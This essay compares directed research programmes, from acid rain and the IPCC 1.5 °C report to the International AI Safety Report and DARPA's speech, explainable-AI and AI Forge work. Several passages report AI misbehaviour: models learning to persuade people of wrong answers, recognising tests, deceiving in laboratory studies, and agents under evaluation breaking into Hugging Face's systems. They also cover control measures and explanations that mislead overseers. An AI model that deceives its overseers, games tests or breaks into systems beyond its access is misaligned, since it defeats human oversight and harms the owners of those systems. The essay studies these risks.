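Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, mostly from burning coal and oil, turn into acids in the atmosphere. By the late 1970s ecologists had linked it to the loss of fish from lakes in Scandinavia, Canada and the north-eastern United States. Congress responded in the Energy Security Act of 1980, which was mainly meant to promote synthetic fuels, many of them made from coal. The act gave a task force of federal agencies ten years to identify the sources of acid rain and evaluate its environmental, social and economic effects. The agencies were then to limit the emissions as far as was "necessary and practicable". The resulting National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program cost more than $500 million.

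Congress chose the problem and the deadline, and the agencies made most of the other decisions. Each agency controlled its own spending, and the programme divided the work into emissions, atmospheric chemistry, lakes, forests, buildings and control technology. Universities would probably not have done some of this research. In 1984 teams sampled about 1,600 lakes in the eastern United States, choosing them statistically so that the results would also apply to lakes they had not sampled. Earlier studies had concentrated on places where scientists already suspected damage. From its national surveys, the programme eventually estimated that about 4 percent of lakes were acidic.

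The programme's first big assessment, planned for 1985, was late. Representative John Dingell asked Congress's auditors, the GAO, to investigate, and *Acid Rain* (1987) covered the delays and the changes of management. The assessment appeared that September under the programme's research director, the geochemist J. Laurence Kulp. Its summary counted a lake as acidified only if its pH was below 5, although many fish and insects suffer between 5 and 6, and water at pH 5 is ten times as acidic as water at pH 6. Scientists and Canadian officials accused the programme of playing down the damage, and Kulp left within weeks. Critics mostly objected to the threshold, which determined how serious the damage looked, rather than the measurements.

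Congress acted before the final results were in. Kulp's *Acid Rain*, an article for the Cato Institute, described the bills of early 1990 as a "crash effort" to cut sulphur dioxide from coal-burning plants by roughly half, or about 10 million tons a year. Members of Congress had been proposing cuts of about that size since the early 1980s, before the programme had produced most of its findings. President George H. W. Bush signed the Clean Air Act amendments in November 1990. In 1991, the programme published its integrated assessment, which was supposed to bring together the causes, effects and costs.

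An earlier report might not have helped much either. Legislators bargaining over the law needed to know what a cut of 8 million tons would achieve compared with one of 12 million, for which lakes, and at what cost. That meant connecting emissions in Ohio to acid falling on New York's Adirondack mountains, then to fish, and finally to money. The programme had specialists on each link but spent little on connecting their work, and the atmospheric model needed for the central link was not ready until late in the decade. Edward Rubin, Lester Lave and Granger Morgan argued in *Keeping Climate Research Relevant* (1991) that the programme had produced good science without giving policymakers the assessment they needed. The programme's own oversight board advised future programmes to put assessment first and plan the research around it.

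The delay also suited the Reagan administration, which opposed new controls and spent much of the 1980s saying that the country needed more research first. The ten-year study made that position easy to defend. A faster programme might have removed the excuse without ending the administration's opposition.

The programme's defenders reply that Congress was using its findings long before the final report. Researchers had documented that the pollution travels hundreds of miles across state and national borders, and that power stations produced two-thirds of the country's sulphur dioxide and one-third of its nitrogen oxides. These findings supported a national law aimed at power stations. The amendments gave each plant a limited number of tradable permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which required an agreed figure for each plant's past emissions. The statute took its 1985 emission rates from the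 programme's own inventory, which is even better evidence that Congress used the programme's work.

The inventory therefore helped Congress design the law. The more expensive research on lakes and forests had much less visible influence on how far the law cut emissions. Congress nevertheless kept the programme going and, as a later report by the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program recounts, asked it to report periodically on acid rain. The report due in 1996 reached Congress in August 1998, after New York State threatened to sue. A later one, summarised in the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*, concluded that the cuts had far exceeded their goals at a fraction of the predicted cost. By then the programme had a question it could answer well because there was a policy to evaluate.

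### The Paris request

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, assesses published climate research but does none of its own. It let governments write the questions for a 2001 synthesis report, but the process was improvised and only a few governments took part. The Paris climate conference went much further in December 2015 by inviting the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of warming of 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels and on the emissions pathways that would keep to that limit. At the same conference, delegates agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C, a limit small island states had long demanded.

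So governments adopted the target before asking what it involved. Earlier in 2015, a dialogue between experts and negotiators had concluded that the science on 1.5 °C was "less robust" than that on 2 °C. The IPCC's 2014 assessment had found only a few studies of how to bring warming back below 1.5 °C by 2100. In *Taking science by surprise*, Livingston and Rummukainen (2020) use the episode to examine the IPCC's role in organising research, which scholars had discussed much less than its influence on policy.

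The IPCC organised this research mainly by setting a deadline. For the report to consider a paper, it had to be submitted by November 2017 and accepted by May 2018. A group of climate modellers set up a project called HAPPI, which ran models many times under present conditions and with 1.5 °C and 2 °C of warming. The standard experiments compared emissions paths and were badly suited to isolating the effect of half a degree. Other teams took models they had built to study a 2 °C limit and tightened the limit to 1.5 °C. Joeri Rogelj and colleagues published results from six such models in March 2018, and none could limit warming to 1.5 °C in a scenario of hostile, inward-looking regions. The IPCC report, published that October, included 90 pathways consistent with 1.5 °C.

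Some national funders offered grants for this work, but far less than Myers's figures for biomedicine suggest it would take to redirect a whole research community. It was a small change for the modellers, who kept their models, data and colleagues and changed only the target. They also knew that governments would read the result.

### Carbon removal and what the models assumed

The argument over the report is mostly about how the pathways reach 1.5 °C. The models search for the cheapest combination of energy sources, land use and technology that satisfies a constraint on carbon dioxide, roughly:

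total emissions − total removals ≤ remaining carbon budget

The IPCC estimated that, from the start of 2018, the world could emit another 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and have a two-in-three chance of keeping warming within 1.5 °C. The world was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year, so this budget would last ten years at that rate. But a scenario with another 1,000 billion tonnes of emissions can still meet the budget if people later remove 580 billion tonnes from the air. In most models, this removal came largely from growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide.

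The IPCC illustrated the range with four pathways. In one, demand for energy falls so far that the world needs none of this technology. In another, the technology removes 1,191 billion tonnes by 2100, equal to 28 years of emissions. Energy crops in that pathway cover 7.2 million square kilometres by 2050, an area almost as large as Australia. Nobody had operated the technology near that scale.

Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters had already called reliance on large-scale carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" in *The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016). Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argue in *Politics of anticipation* that scenarios can help create the politics they describe. Once an authoritative panel publishes a scenario with large-scale removal, governments can plan as if somebody will provide it. The form of the request made such scenarios more likely to be published, because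 a modeller who has to hit 1.5 °C will look for assumptions that make it possible, and a run that finds no solution does not become a pathway in the report.

In the modellers' defence, they were already relying on large-scale carbon removal in 2 °C scenarios well before Paris, so the request for a 1.5 °C report only increased that reliance. The IPCC report also warned that removal at scale was unproven, and its comparison of four pathways showed how much more removal the world would need if it delayed cutting emissions.

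The request improved the choice of questions in the half of the report on impacts. Island governments clearly needed comparisons between 1.5 °C and 2 °C of warming, and climate scientists had made few of them. The report estimated that coral reefs would decline by 70 to 90 percent at 1.5 °C and by more than 99 percent at 2 °C. It is harder to say whether the request improved the questions about pathways, because governments had fixed the end point and the research could mainly show what one would have to assume to get there.

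The attention may also have displaced research on higher temperatures. Florian Jehn and colleagues counted the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports for *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (2022) and found that the emphasis had moved towards warming of 2 °C or less, although the world was heading for more. The Paris request cannot account for the whole shift, but it encouraged a focus on lower temperatures.

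### Relevant, credible and legitimate

Policymakers used the 1.5 °C report. The following year, Britain adopted a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050, and its official advisers had drawn on the report in recommending that target. Pearce and Lindemer, in *Communications*, trace how campaigners turned one of the report's paragraphs into the claim that the world had 12 years left to prevent dangerous climate change.

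*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash et al., 2003) offers an influential explanation of why some expert advice gets used. It argues that efforts to apply science are more likely to work when people see the information as relevant to their decision, scientifically credible and legitimate. Legitimate here means that whoever produced the information treated the various interests fairly. Improving one of these qualities often weakens another. For example, involving officials can make a report more relevant but give scientists reason to doubt it.

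Most of the acid rain research was credible, but much of it was not relevant to the bargain Congress had to strike, and the 1987 summary damaged the programme's reputation for fairness. The 1.5 °C report was relevant from the start because the governments that would read it had written the question and chosen the date. Government delegates also approve the summary of every IPCC report line by line, which makes it harder to disown later. Even so, in December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped the annual climate conference from "welcoming" the report that the Paris conference had requested. The report's relevance also led to an argument about its credibility, over carbon removal. Livingston and Rummukainen, in *Making policy-relevant knowledge in the IPCC Special Report on 1.5 degrees*, describe the IPCC as keeping a fine balance between relevance and credibility.

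These criteria are easier to apply afterwards than in advance, since anyone can call a report relevant once a government has acted on it. They also don't account for whether policymakers requested the report before or after making their decision. In Paris, governments had already decided and wanted to know the implications, whereas Congress commissioned the acid rain study while it was still divided over whether to act. A report can also meet all three criteria and still lead researchers to work on a poor question, so its use by policymakers is weak evidence that the research improved.

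### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support something similar for AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, to lead it. Mila, his research institute, describes the IPCC as the inspiration in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). The UK government set out the commission in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). It asked for a summary of existing research with a "narrowly defined scope", and for "areas of research priority", but excluded new research and policy recommendations. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute help run the secretariat, which Britain has promised to provide until governments agree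 on a permanent international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. It concentrates on risks from the most capable general-purpose systems, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and effects on jobs. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already criticised the project for its narrow scope and limited set of participants. Bengio says the change followed extensive consultation and avoids duplicating the work of a newer UN panel with a wider remit. The narrower scope leaves more room for alignment but somewhat weakens the claim that the report covers what governments in general worry about.

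Governments have less control over the text of the International AI Safety Report than over IPCC reports. Countries at the Bletchley summit could each nominate an expert to an advisory panel, and the UK government's list of members includes Canada's chief science adviser and a computing professor from Brazil. Under the original rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the panel was to meet at least twice per report and comment on drafts. Bengio was to seek consensus but had the final say on scope, authors and wording. Members who still disagreed could have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix. For the 2026 edition, the panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had "full discretion" over the content.

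This lets the writers state an unwelcome finding without negotiating it with 30 governments, but it also gives governments less of a stake in the result. The UK government named the United States among the countries behind the first edition, but the United States declined to back the second. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 draft, as did universities and civil society groups. The companies know things about their systems that outsiders don't, but they also have an interest in how the report describes them.

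### Gaps in the evidence on alignment

Bengio and colleagues call alignment "an open scientific problem" and say it is unclear whether existing lines of research will be enough as systems become more capable. Two experiments in the report illustrate why. In one, AI systems trained on human feedback, a flawed measure of what people wanted, became better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but the answers were not correct more often. In the other, researchers used a good measure, whether an agent collected a coin, but the coin was always in the same place during training. The agent learned to go to that place instead, and ignored the coin when they moved it.

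Bengio and colleagues then list gaps "to guide future research". On loss of control, they say the field lacks detailed accounts of how it could happen and estimates of how the relevant abilities will develop. Nobody knows at what point a model would be dangerous enough to justify compulsory safeguards, or whether the deceptive behaviour researchers provoke in laboratories would lead to a real loss of control. Safeguards against determined attackers have improved slowly. Developers seldom apply methods for interpreting a model's internal computations, or mathematical proofs of safety, to the systems they sell, and experts disagree about how promising these are.

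Most of the gaps on loss of control concern how to judge the danger, which a regulator deciding when to act would ask about. They give less direction to someone trying to build a more trustworthy system. The report describes several approaches to that, including using AI systems to oversee other AI systems and building systems that make predictions without pursuing goals, but it does not rank them. The second is the approach of LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded, so ranking them would have put him in Weinberg's position of judge and plaintiff. Like the Royal Society's recommendations of 1946, which Polanyi found so empty, the list of gaps comes with no money, though it is more specific than they were.

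The report also dates quickly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl conceded this in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, when they published the first of two interim updates in 2025. The second, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management. By comparison, the IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each cycle of its main reports.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, reviewed the incident in September. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment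 that allowed it had come together in a real system. The two statements can both be true because they rely on different definitions of loss of control. The February definition requires that people have no clear path to regaining control, and people did stop these agents. The UN panel's covers any system that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop. Still, a researcher who had used the February report to decide which risks were remote would have needed to reconsider within months.

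### Whether researchers changed topic

The 2026 edition describes new experiments on deception and on models that recognise when someone is testing them. In their update on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues do not credit the first edition with prompting any of this work, and it would be hard to show that it did. Researchers were studying deceptive AI before the Bletchley summit, companies have their own reasons to study it, and other lists of priorities, such as the Singapore Consensus of 2025, include many of the same topics. The effect of the 1.5 °C request is easier to trace because the request concerned a specific number that few people had studied.

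The Paris request also asked for something the existing literature could not supply. The Bletchley governments asked what was known about the risks, which a good summary can answer without new experiments. A request closer to the Paris one would name a quantity and a date. Governments could ask how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one as the gap between them grows, and promise to assess whatever results researchers had published within two years. Many laboratories already have the models and much of the expertise to work on this, so their researchers would not have to change direction much. The carbon removal dispute suggests that if governments asked only for ways to make such supervision succeed, researchers would have reason to choose assumptions under which it does. Governments would therefore have to ask for the failures as well.

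## Speech recognition and explainable AI: research directed by DARPA

DARPA, the US defence research agency, was setting numerical targets and deadlines long before the Paris conference did, and it also funds the work. In 1971 it asked for a machine, to be built within five years, that could understand sentences drawn from a 1,000-word vocabulary with errors below 10 percent. One team easily beat the target, but the agency stopped funding speech recognition anyway. In 2017 it began paying researchers to build AI systems that could explain their decisions, although there was no agreed way to score an explanation. That work was close to alignment research, and a programme that the Trump administration requested in July 2025 is even closer.

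### How DARPA chooses

Congress sets DARPA's budget, about $4 billion a year, and the defense secretary has formal authority over everything else. *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation* quotes the original charter: "ARPA will do what the Secretary of Defense wants it to do" (ARPA became DARPA in 1972). Secretaries seldom use that power to pick programmes. The director names broad areas of interest and programme managers propose the programmes, as Windham explains in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*. He calls the process mostly "bottom-up", but the proposals come from a small group of officials, roughly 100 managers who oversee thousands of researchers (Computing Community Consortium, 2021).

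Managers come from universities, companies and the armed forces, and according to DARPA's *Program Managers*, they typically stay for less than five years. A new manager therefore starts turning an idea into a programme at once. According to The Learning Agency, an education research group, many do this by answering eight questions that George Heilmeier wrote while he directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977. What are you trying to do, without jargon? How do people do it now, and where does current practice fall short? What is new in your approach, and why should it work? Who cares? What are the risks, what will it cost, and how long will it take? What midterm and final exams would show whether it is succeeding?

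To answer the last question, the manager must choose a measure of success before the research begins. Once the director approves the programme, the manager publishes a call for proposals and picks several teams to work on the same problem, usually with different methods. The teams work under contract towards milestones, and the manager can drop a team that misses them, give more money to another, or end the programme early. Other experts review the proposals, but the manager has far more discretion over which to fund than an NIH official working from a panel's ranking.

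Politicians choose the budget and occasionally the problem, while DARPA's managers choose most problems, the projects and the measure of success. Researchers propose methods within the limits of the call for proposals. This lets one well-informed person back an idea that a committee would disagree about, and stop it quickly if it fails. It suits long problems less well, because a problem that takes 15 years will outlast three managers, each of whom arrives wanting to start something new.

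### The Mansfield Amendment

For most of the 1960s, the agency's computing office gave a few universities large sums for AI and mostly let them choose their own problems. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) recounts that the field's growth depended largely on public money, most of it from DARPA and other defence agencies. A change in the rules for defence research could therefore affect most of American AI at once.

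Congress made such a change in 1969, during the Vietnam War. A provision named after Senator Mike Mansfield barred the Defense Department from funding research unless it had, as quoted by The Portal Wiki, a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to pay for basic science, so that universities would depend less on the military. The department applied his test more widely than the law required. According to Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970), it also stopped some projects funded with money from earlier years. Within months, the House voted to drop the restriction. Congress then settled on a weaker version, which required only that the research have, in the defense secretary's opinion, a potential relationship to the military.

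The strict wording lasted a year, but it influenced AI for longer. Managers had learned that they might have to defend each project to Congress, and a project with an obvious military user was easier to defend. When Heilmeier took over in 1975, he pressed AI laboratories for applications such as interpreting sonar signals and reading Morse code. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, their history of DARPA's later AI spending, call this cooler period an "AI Autumn". The amendment was only partly to blame. AI researchers had delivered much less than they promised, and Heilmeier would probably have demanded applications without any prompting from Congress. Still, the episode shows that politicians can influence which problems researchers work on, without naming any, by changing what officials have to justify.

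### A thousand words in five years

The speech programme began when Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, asked whether a machine could understand connected speech. In 1971, a study group of scientists under Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, set specific requirements. The system had to accept continuous speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an artificial grammar, on a narrow subject. Fewer than 10 percent of sentences could produce semantic errors, meaning wrong responses to what the speaker wanted. The system could use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech.

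DARPA's speech recognition programme, which cost about $3 million a year, was very ambitious, since researchers had almost no experience with connected speech. John Pierce of Bell Labs had argued in 1969 that the field attracted money through glamour and lacked scientific discipline. Five organisations began work, and after a review partway through, DARPA narrowed the effort to three system builders: Carnegie Mellon University, the engineering firm BBN, and the System Development Corporation, which worked with the research institute SRI. They demonstrated four systems in September 1976, according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*.

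| System | Builder | Sentences understood | Average number of words possible at each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 95% | 33 |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | about 90% | 33 |
| HWIM | BBN | 44% | about 196 |
| SDC system | System Development Corporation | 24% | 105 |

Harpy recognised 1,011 words and needed only about 30 million instructions for each second of speech, a tenth of what the target allowed. It combined every sentence the grammar permitted, with the possible pronunciations of each word, into one network of about 15,000 states. As sound came in, it followed the most promising paths through the network and discarded the rest, a technique now called beam search. This simpler search did better than Hearsay-II, which combined many kinds of knowledge about sound, grammar and meaning, as Newell's group had expected successful systems to do. Harpy borrowed from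 Dragon, which the graduate student James Baker had built at Carnegie Mellon using statistics on which sounds follow which. The target had left room for different methods, which turned out to be one of the programme's best decisions.

However, the target was flawed because it fixed the size of the vocabulary but not how tightly the grammar could restrict the next word. As the table's last column shows, Harpy usually had to choose among about 33 words, whereas BBN's system had to choose among nearly six times as many. BBN's system scored worse, although its task was harder and more useful. Researchers at IBM soon proposed a measure called perplexity, which is the number of equally likely words a recogniser is in effect choosing between. This allowed researchers to compare scores from tasks of different difficulty.

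DARPA did not fund the follow-on programme that the researchers wanted, even though the speech work had met its specifications. *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article, lists the agency's frustration with that work among the setbacks of the 1970s. Harpy was of little use to the military. People had to keep to its grammar, and a typical research computer of the day, running about a third of a million instructions a second, would have needed around a minute and a half to process one second of speech. The specifications had described a good experiment, but Heilmeier wanted results that the armed forces could adopt, so the agency judged the outcome as a product.

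### Shared tests and published error rates

DARPA returned to speech in the mid-1980s, and its programme manager Charles Wayne organised the work differently. The distrust that Pierce had voiced persisted, so Wayne needed results that sceptical officials could check. The agency paid for large collections of recorded speech with accurate transcripts, which every team could use to build its system. One of them, Resource Management, had more than 21,000 recordings of people reading questions about naval ships, from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, held some recordings back. It periodically sent these to all the teams, scored the transcripts they returned and published the results. The teams then met and explained what they had done.

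The score was the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here *N* is the number of words the person spoke, *S* is the number the system replaced with other words, *D* is the number it left out and *I* is the number it added. If someone says "show all ships in port" and the system writes "show tall ships port", it has made one substitution and one deletion in five words, an error rate of 40 percent. A computer can calculate this quickly, and a team cannot improve its score by describing its work more attractively.

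Progress was steady for a long time. By the end of the 1980s, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx system recognized about 96 percent of the words in the naval questions correctly, for speakers it had not been trained on. DARPA then moved on to newspaper text, radio news and telephone conversations. On telephone conversations, IBM's reported error rate fell from 43 percent in 1995 to 15.2 percent in 2004, an average of 11 percent a year. Most of these gains came from small improvements that rival teams copied from one another within months. DARPA's choice of measure probably helped the field more than any project it selected. Companies had good reasons to work on speech recognition, but they had less reason to publish their failures in a form that could be compared with other teams' results.

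The tests also narrowed the range of approaches that researchers tried. In 1996 Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan published a paper arguing that speech researchers should be more willing to increase error rates. A new approach usually does worse at first than one that hundreds of people have spent a decade refining, and a team facing an evaluation every year has little reason to accept worse results. Bourlard and Morgan had a personal stake in the argument, because most of the field had shown limited interest in their work combining neural networks with the standard statistical method.

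Later events supported them. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton and his students at the University of Toronto used deep neural networks to beat the established methods at recognising speech sounds. Hinton's main backing for such work had come from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which supported researchers for years at a time without setting them milestones. But his group demonstrated its result on TIMIT, a set of recordings that DARPA had commissioned in the 1980s. Everyone in speech recognition knew what a good score on TIMIT was, so they could not easily dismiss the result. This helped neural networks win acceptance quickly, even though the same measure had earlier helped keep them at the margins.

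Two features of speech recognition made this possible. First, human transcribers could supply the right answer, and a lower error rate on varied speech was close to what users wanted. Second, a speech recogniser could not behave differently because someone was testing it. Alignment researchers can't safely assume either condition. People may be unable to tell whether a very capable system's answer is right, and some models already recognise tests.

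### Explainable AI

DARPA ran into the problem of the right answer when it turned to explanation. By 2015, neural networks could classify images better than earlier software, but neither their users nor their builders could say why they gave a particular answer. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, says the agency wanted to help users understand, trust and effectively manage such systems. David Gunning, the programme manager, presented the plan to potential applicants in August 2016, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021.

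Gunning's 2017 update on the programme defines the problem through questions that a user should be able to answer, including when the system fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. Eleven teams built explainable systems. Some trained neural networks to produce explanations along with their answers, while others used models whose structure people could follow or built simpler models to approximate opaque ones. Psychologists at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition studied what makes explanations work, and the Naval Research Laboratory was responsible for evaluation. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the programme needed advances in models, in the interfaces that present explanations and in the psychology of explanation.

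The plan had five measures of a good explanation. Users had to find it clear and useful. It should give them an accurate mental model of the system, which a researcher could test by asking them to predict what the system would do next. It should also improve their performance on a task, lead them to trust the system appropriately and, ideally, help them correct its mistakes. Trust was the most awkward to measure, because more trust is an improvement only when the system is reliable. An experimenter therefore has to check whether users rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

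About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, some 1,900 of them under researchers' supervision and the rest mostly online. All 11 teams found that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them, and complicated ones could make people do worse by giving them too much to think about. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, which is encouraging for oversight. Letting users give the system advice, as a team at the University of California, Berkeley did with a driving model, increased trust more than explanations alone. Gunning and colleagues also found that an explanation's apparent value could change as a user gained experience. They concluded that no single technique would suit everyone, since a developer looking for a fault and a soldier deciding whether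 to rely on a system need different explanations.

These results about people are useful, but an explanation can satisfy a user, and even help them with a task, without describing what the model computed. That matters a great deal for alignment. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several popular methods that highlight the parts of an image a network supposedly relied on. When they scrambled the network's parameters, erasing what it had learned, some of the methods still produced nearly the same highlights, which a person would have found just as convincing. Gagan Bansal and colleagues later found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. If a system might be misleading its overseers, their approval of an explanation is weak evidence about what the system is doing.

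The teams also tackled different tasks with different experiments, so their results were never ranked on a common scale as the speech results were. A stricter manager could have imposed a common test, but so little was known about measuring explanations that this might have led 11 teams to work on improving the wrong measure. Letting them try different measures was probably the better choice.

It is hard to determine how much DARPA changed the field. Researchers had published LIME, still one of the best-known explanation methods, six months before Gunning's presentation. Work on tracing circuits inside neural networks, which much alignment research now draws on, developed mainly at Google and OpenAI. But the programme helped fund an MIT project in which David Bau and colleagues found the units that drew trees in an image-generating network, switched them off and saw the trees disappear from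 the picture. That experiment directly tested a claim about the model's internal workings, without asking users whether they were satisfied. Gunning's question had been about users, but his teams had enough freedom to work on a different one.

### Rewarding one task out of two

A 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom helps explain why the two programmes turned out so differently. In the model, someone works on two tasks, but their employer can measure only one. Paying for results on the measured task makes the person work harder on it and less on the other. If the second task is important enough, the employer does better to pay a fixed salary instead.

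Suppose a laboratory has 10 units of effort. It can spend *a* units on making explanations that users rate highly and *b* units on making them faithful to the model. The research is worth

V = 2√a + 4√b, where a + b = 10.

The square roots mean that each additional unit on a task adds less than the one before. If the funder rewards only *a*, the laboratory spends everything on it and produces 2√10 ≈ 6.3. If the funder rewards neither and the researchers split their time evenly, they produce 2√5 + 4√5 ≈ 13.4. The best division equalises what one more unit would add to each task:

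1/√a = 2/√b, so b = 4a.

That gives two units on ratings and eight on faithfulness, worth about 14.1. Paying for ratings therefore halves the value of the research, even though the ratings improve. Making up for this with more money would be expensive, because with only *a* rewarded, the laboratory would need 45 units of effort to match what an even split achieves with 10.

The speech programme largely escaped this problem because nearly everything its funders wanted affected the error rate. Faster computers, better statistics and more recordings all lowered it. The exception was work on new approaches that would produce results only after several years, which Bourlard and his colleagues thought the tests were driving out. In explainable AI, much of an explanation's value lay in its faithfulness, which users' ratings hardly measured.

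Unlike the researchers in the example, many real researchers would work on faithfulness because they care about it, and a programme manager can notice good work that has no score. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people as an alternative to dropping incentives altogether. A government could reward some teams for performance on a shared test and pay others a steady grant to look for what the test misses. Speech research ended up with something like this by accident, as DARPA supplied the test and a Canadian institute provided long-term support.

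### Sarewitz's case for direction

Daniel Sarewitz, who with Roger Pielke proposed judging research by whether its users can use it, made the strongest recent case for the DARPA approach in a 2016 essay called *Saving Science*. He dismissed as a "beautiful lie" Vannevar Bush's claim that discoveries come from scientists freely following their curiosity. He argued that the Defense Department drove the development of computers, jet engines, lasers, satellites and the internet by demanding technologies that worked, and that science advanced quickly because someone needed the results.

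Sarewitz argued that directing research improves it by making researchers accountable. When a weapon or a radio fails, the failure exposes the bad science behind it. Researchers who answer mainly to one another can spend years publishing results that nobody else has to rely on. He pointed to biomedicine, where drug companies had been unable to reproduce many prominent laboratory findings. Scientists at the biotechnology firm Amgen could confirm only six of 53 landmark cancer studies. He also praised a Defense Department breast cancer programme in which patients' advocates help choose the research.

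One reply is that Sarewitz mostly cites successful projects. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative had military goals and demanding users, but it fell well short of the machine intelligence it promised. It began in 1983 with plans to spend about a billion dollars on AI and computing, and its showpieces included a self-driving land vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* recounts that the agency's director, Robert Cooper, chose such applications partly to show politicians what they were paying for and to steer research in a "politically explainable direction". Demonstrations chosen for these reasons have to satisfy Congress as much as soldiers.

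Defenders of free inquiry can also point to unplanned benefits. Pierre Azoulay, Danielle Li and others traced NIH grants to later patents by drug companies and found that about half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address. A funder that judged the grants only against their stated goals would have missed about half of these patents. Directed programmes also use ideas from elsewhere. DARPA could call for explainable neural networks because other people had spent decades working on neural networks when the technology had few uses.

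Sarewitz is persuasive about fields in which someone can tell whether the product works. His argument applies best to safeguards for today's AI systems, where it is clear whether an attacker has got past a defence. It applies least well to the part of alignment research that worries people most, which is how to control systems much more capable than their overseers. Nobody can yet test a method for doing this, and a failure might come too late to learn from. Much of this work therefore lacks the outside check that he rightly values, whether officials or scientists choose the questions.

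### The Action Plan and AI Forge

In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of measures for making the United States dominant in AI. The plan recommended that DARPA lead a programme to advance interpretability, control and robustness against attack, with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US safety institute, taking part. It gave a military reason for the programme, noting that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which, as Breaking Defense reported, makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

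In its published response to the consultation on the plan, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had proposed something similar, research "moonshots" on AI reliability and security. After the plan came out, Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy welcomed the DARPA request in a reaction that the institute published. He urged the government to choose topics that industry neglects, such as interactions among several AI agents.

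DARPA called the programme AI Forge. In January 2026 it brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on problems. The result, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), published in June, sets 15 challenges, five in each of the three areas. The White House chose the broad topics, and officials and companies chose the problems within them. University researchers, who are meant to do the work, will propose methods and projects.

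Several of the challenges are clearly alignment research. In the report, DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". To address models that learn the wrong goal in training, it wants systems that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for help. In other challenges, it asks for secure enclosures for AI agents, on the assumption that the agent may not be trustworthy, and for tests that predict real behaviour even if the system can detect that it is being tested. On interpretability, DARPA wants methods that identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and it warns that automated explanations can be fluent but unfaithful. This is a clear advance on the explainable AI programme, whose studies depended heavily on users' responses.

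DARPA's conditions for the research reflect its military purpose. Enclosures must contain an agent "without degrading mission effectiveness", and a mechanism for correcting an agent in operation must not slow the mission down. In a challenge on systems that keep learning after deployment, DARPA states that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, so researchers should make such systems secure. An alignment researcher might have wanted to ask whether to deploy them at all. These conditions also make it harder to propose a safeguard that works only by making a system slower or less capable, even though such a safeguard could be valuable.

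DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that companies underinvest in these problems because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. In the talk *Frontier AI for National Security*, the programme's manager, Marge (2026), goes further and says the market "will not solve this organically". That is plausible for keeping secrets of different classification levels apart, or for tracing failures in a system whose internals an agency cannot inspect. It is less convincing for other challenges, because AI companies already study interpretability and lose customers if attackers can hijack their agents. The companies that helped write the list also had an interest in problems whose solutions they could use. The programme may influence the choice of questions most at universities, where researchers rarely have access to the largest models and the computing power to study them.

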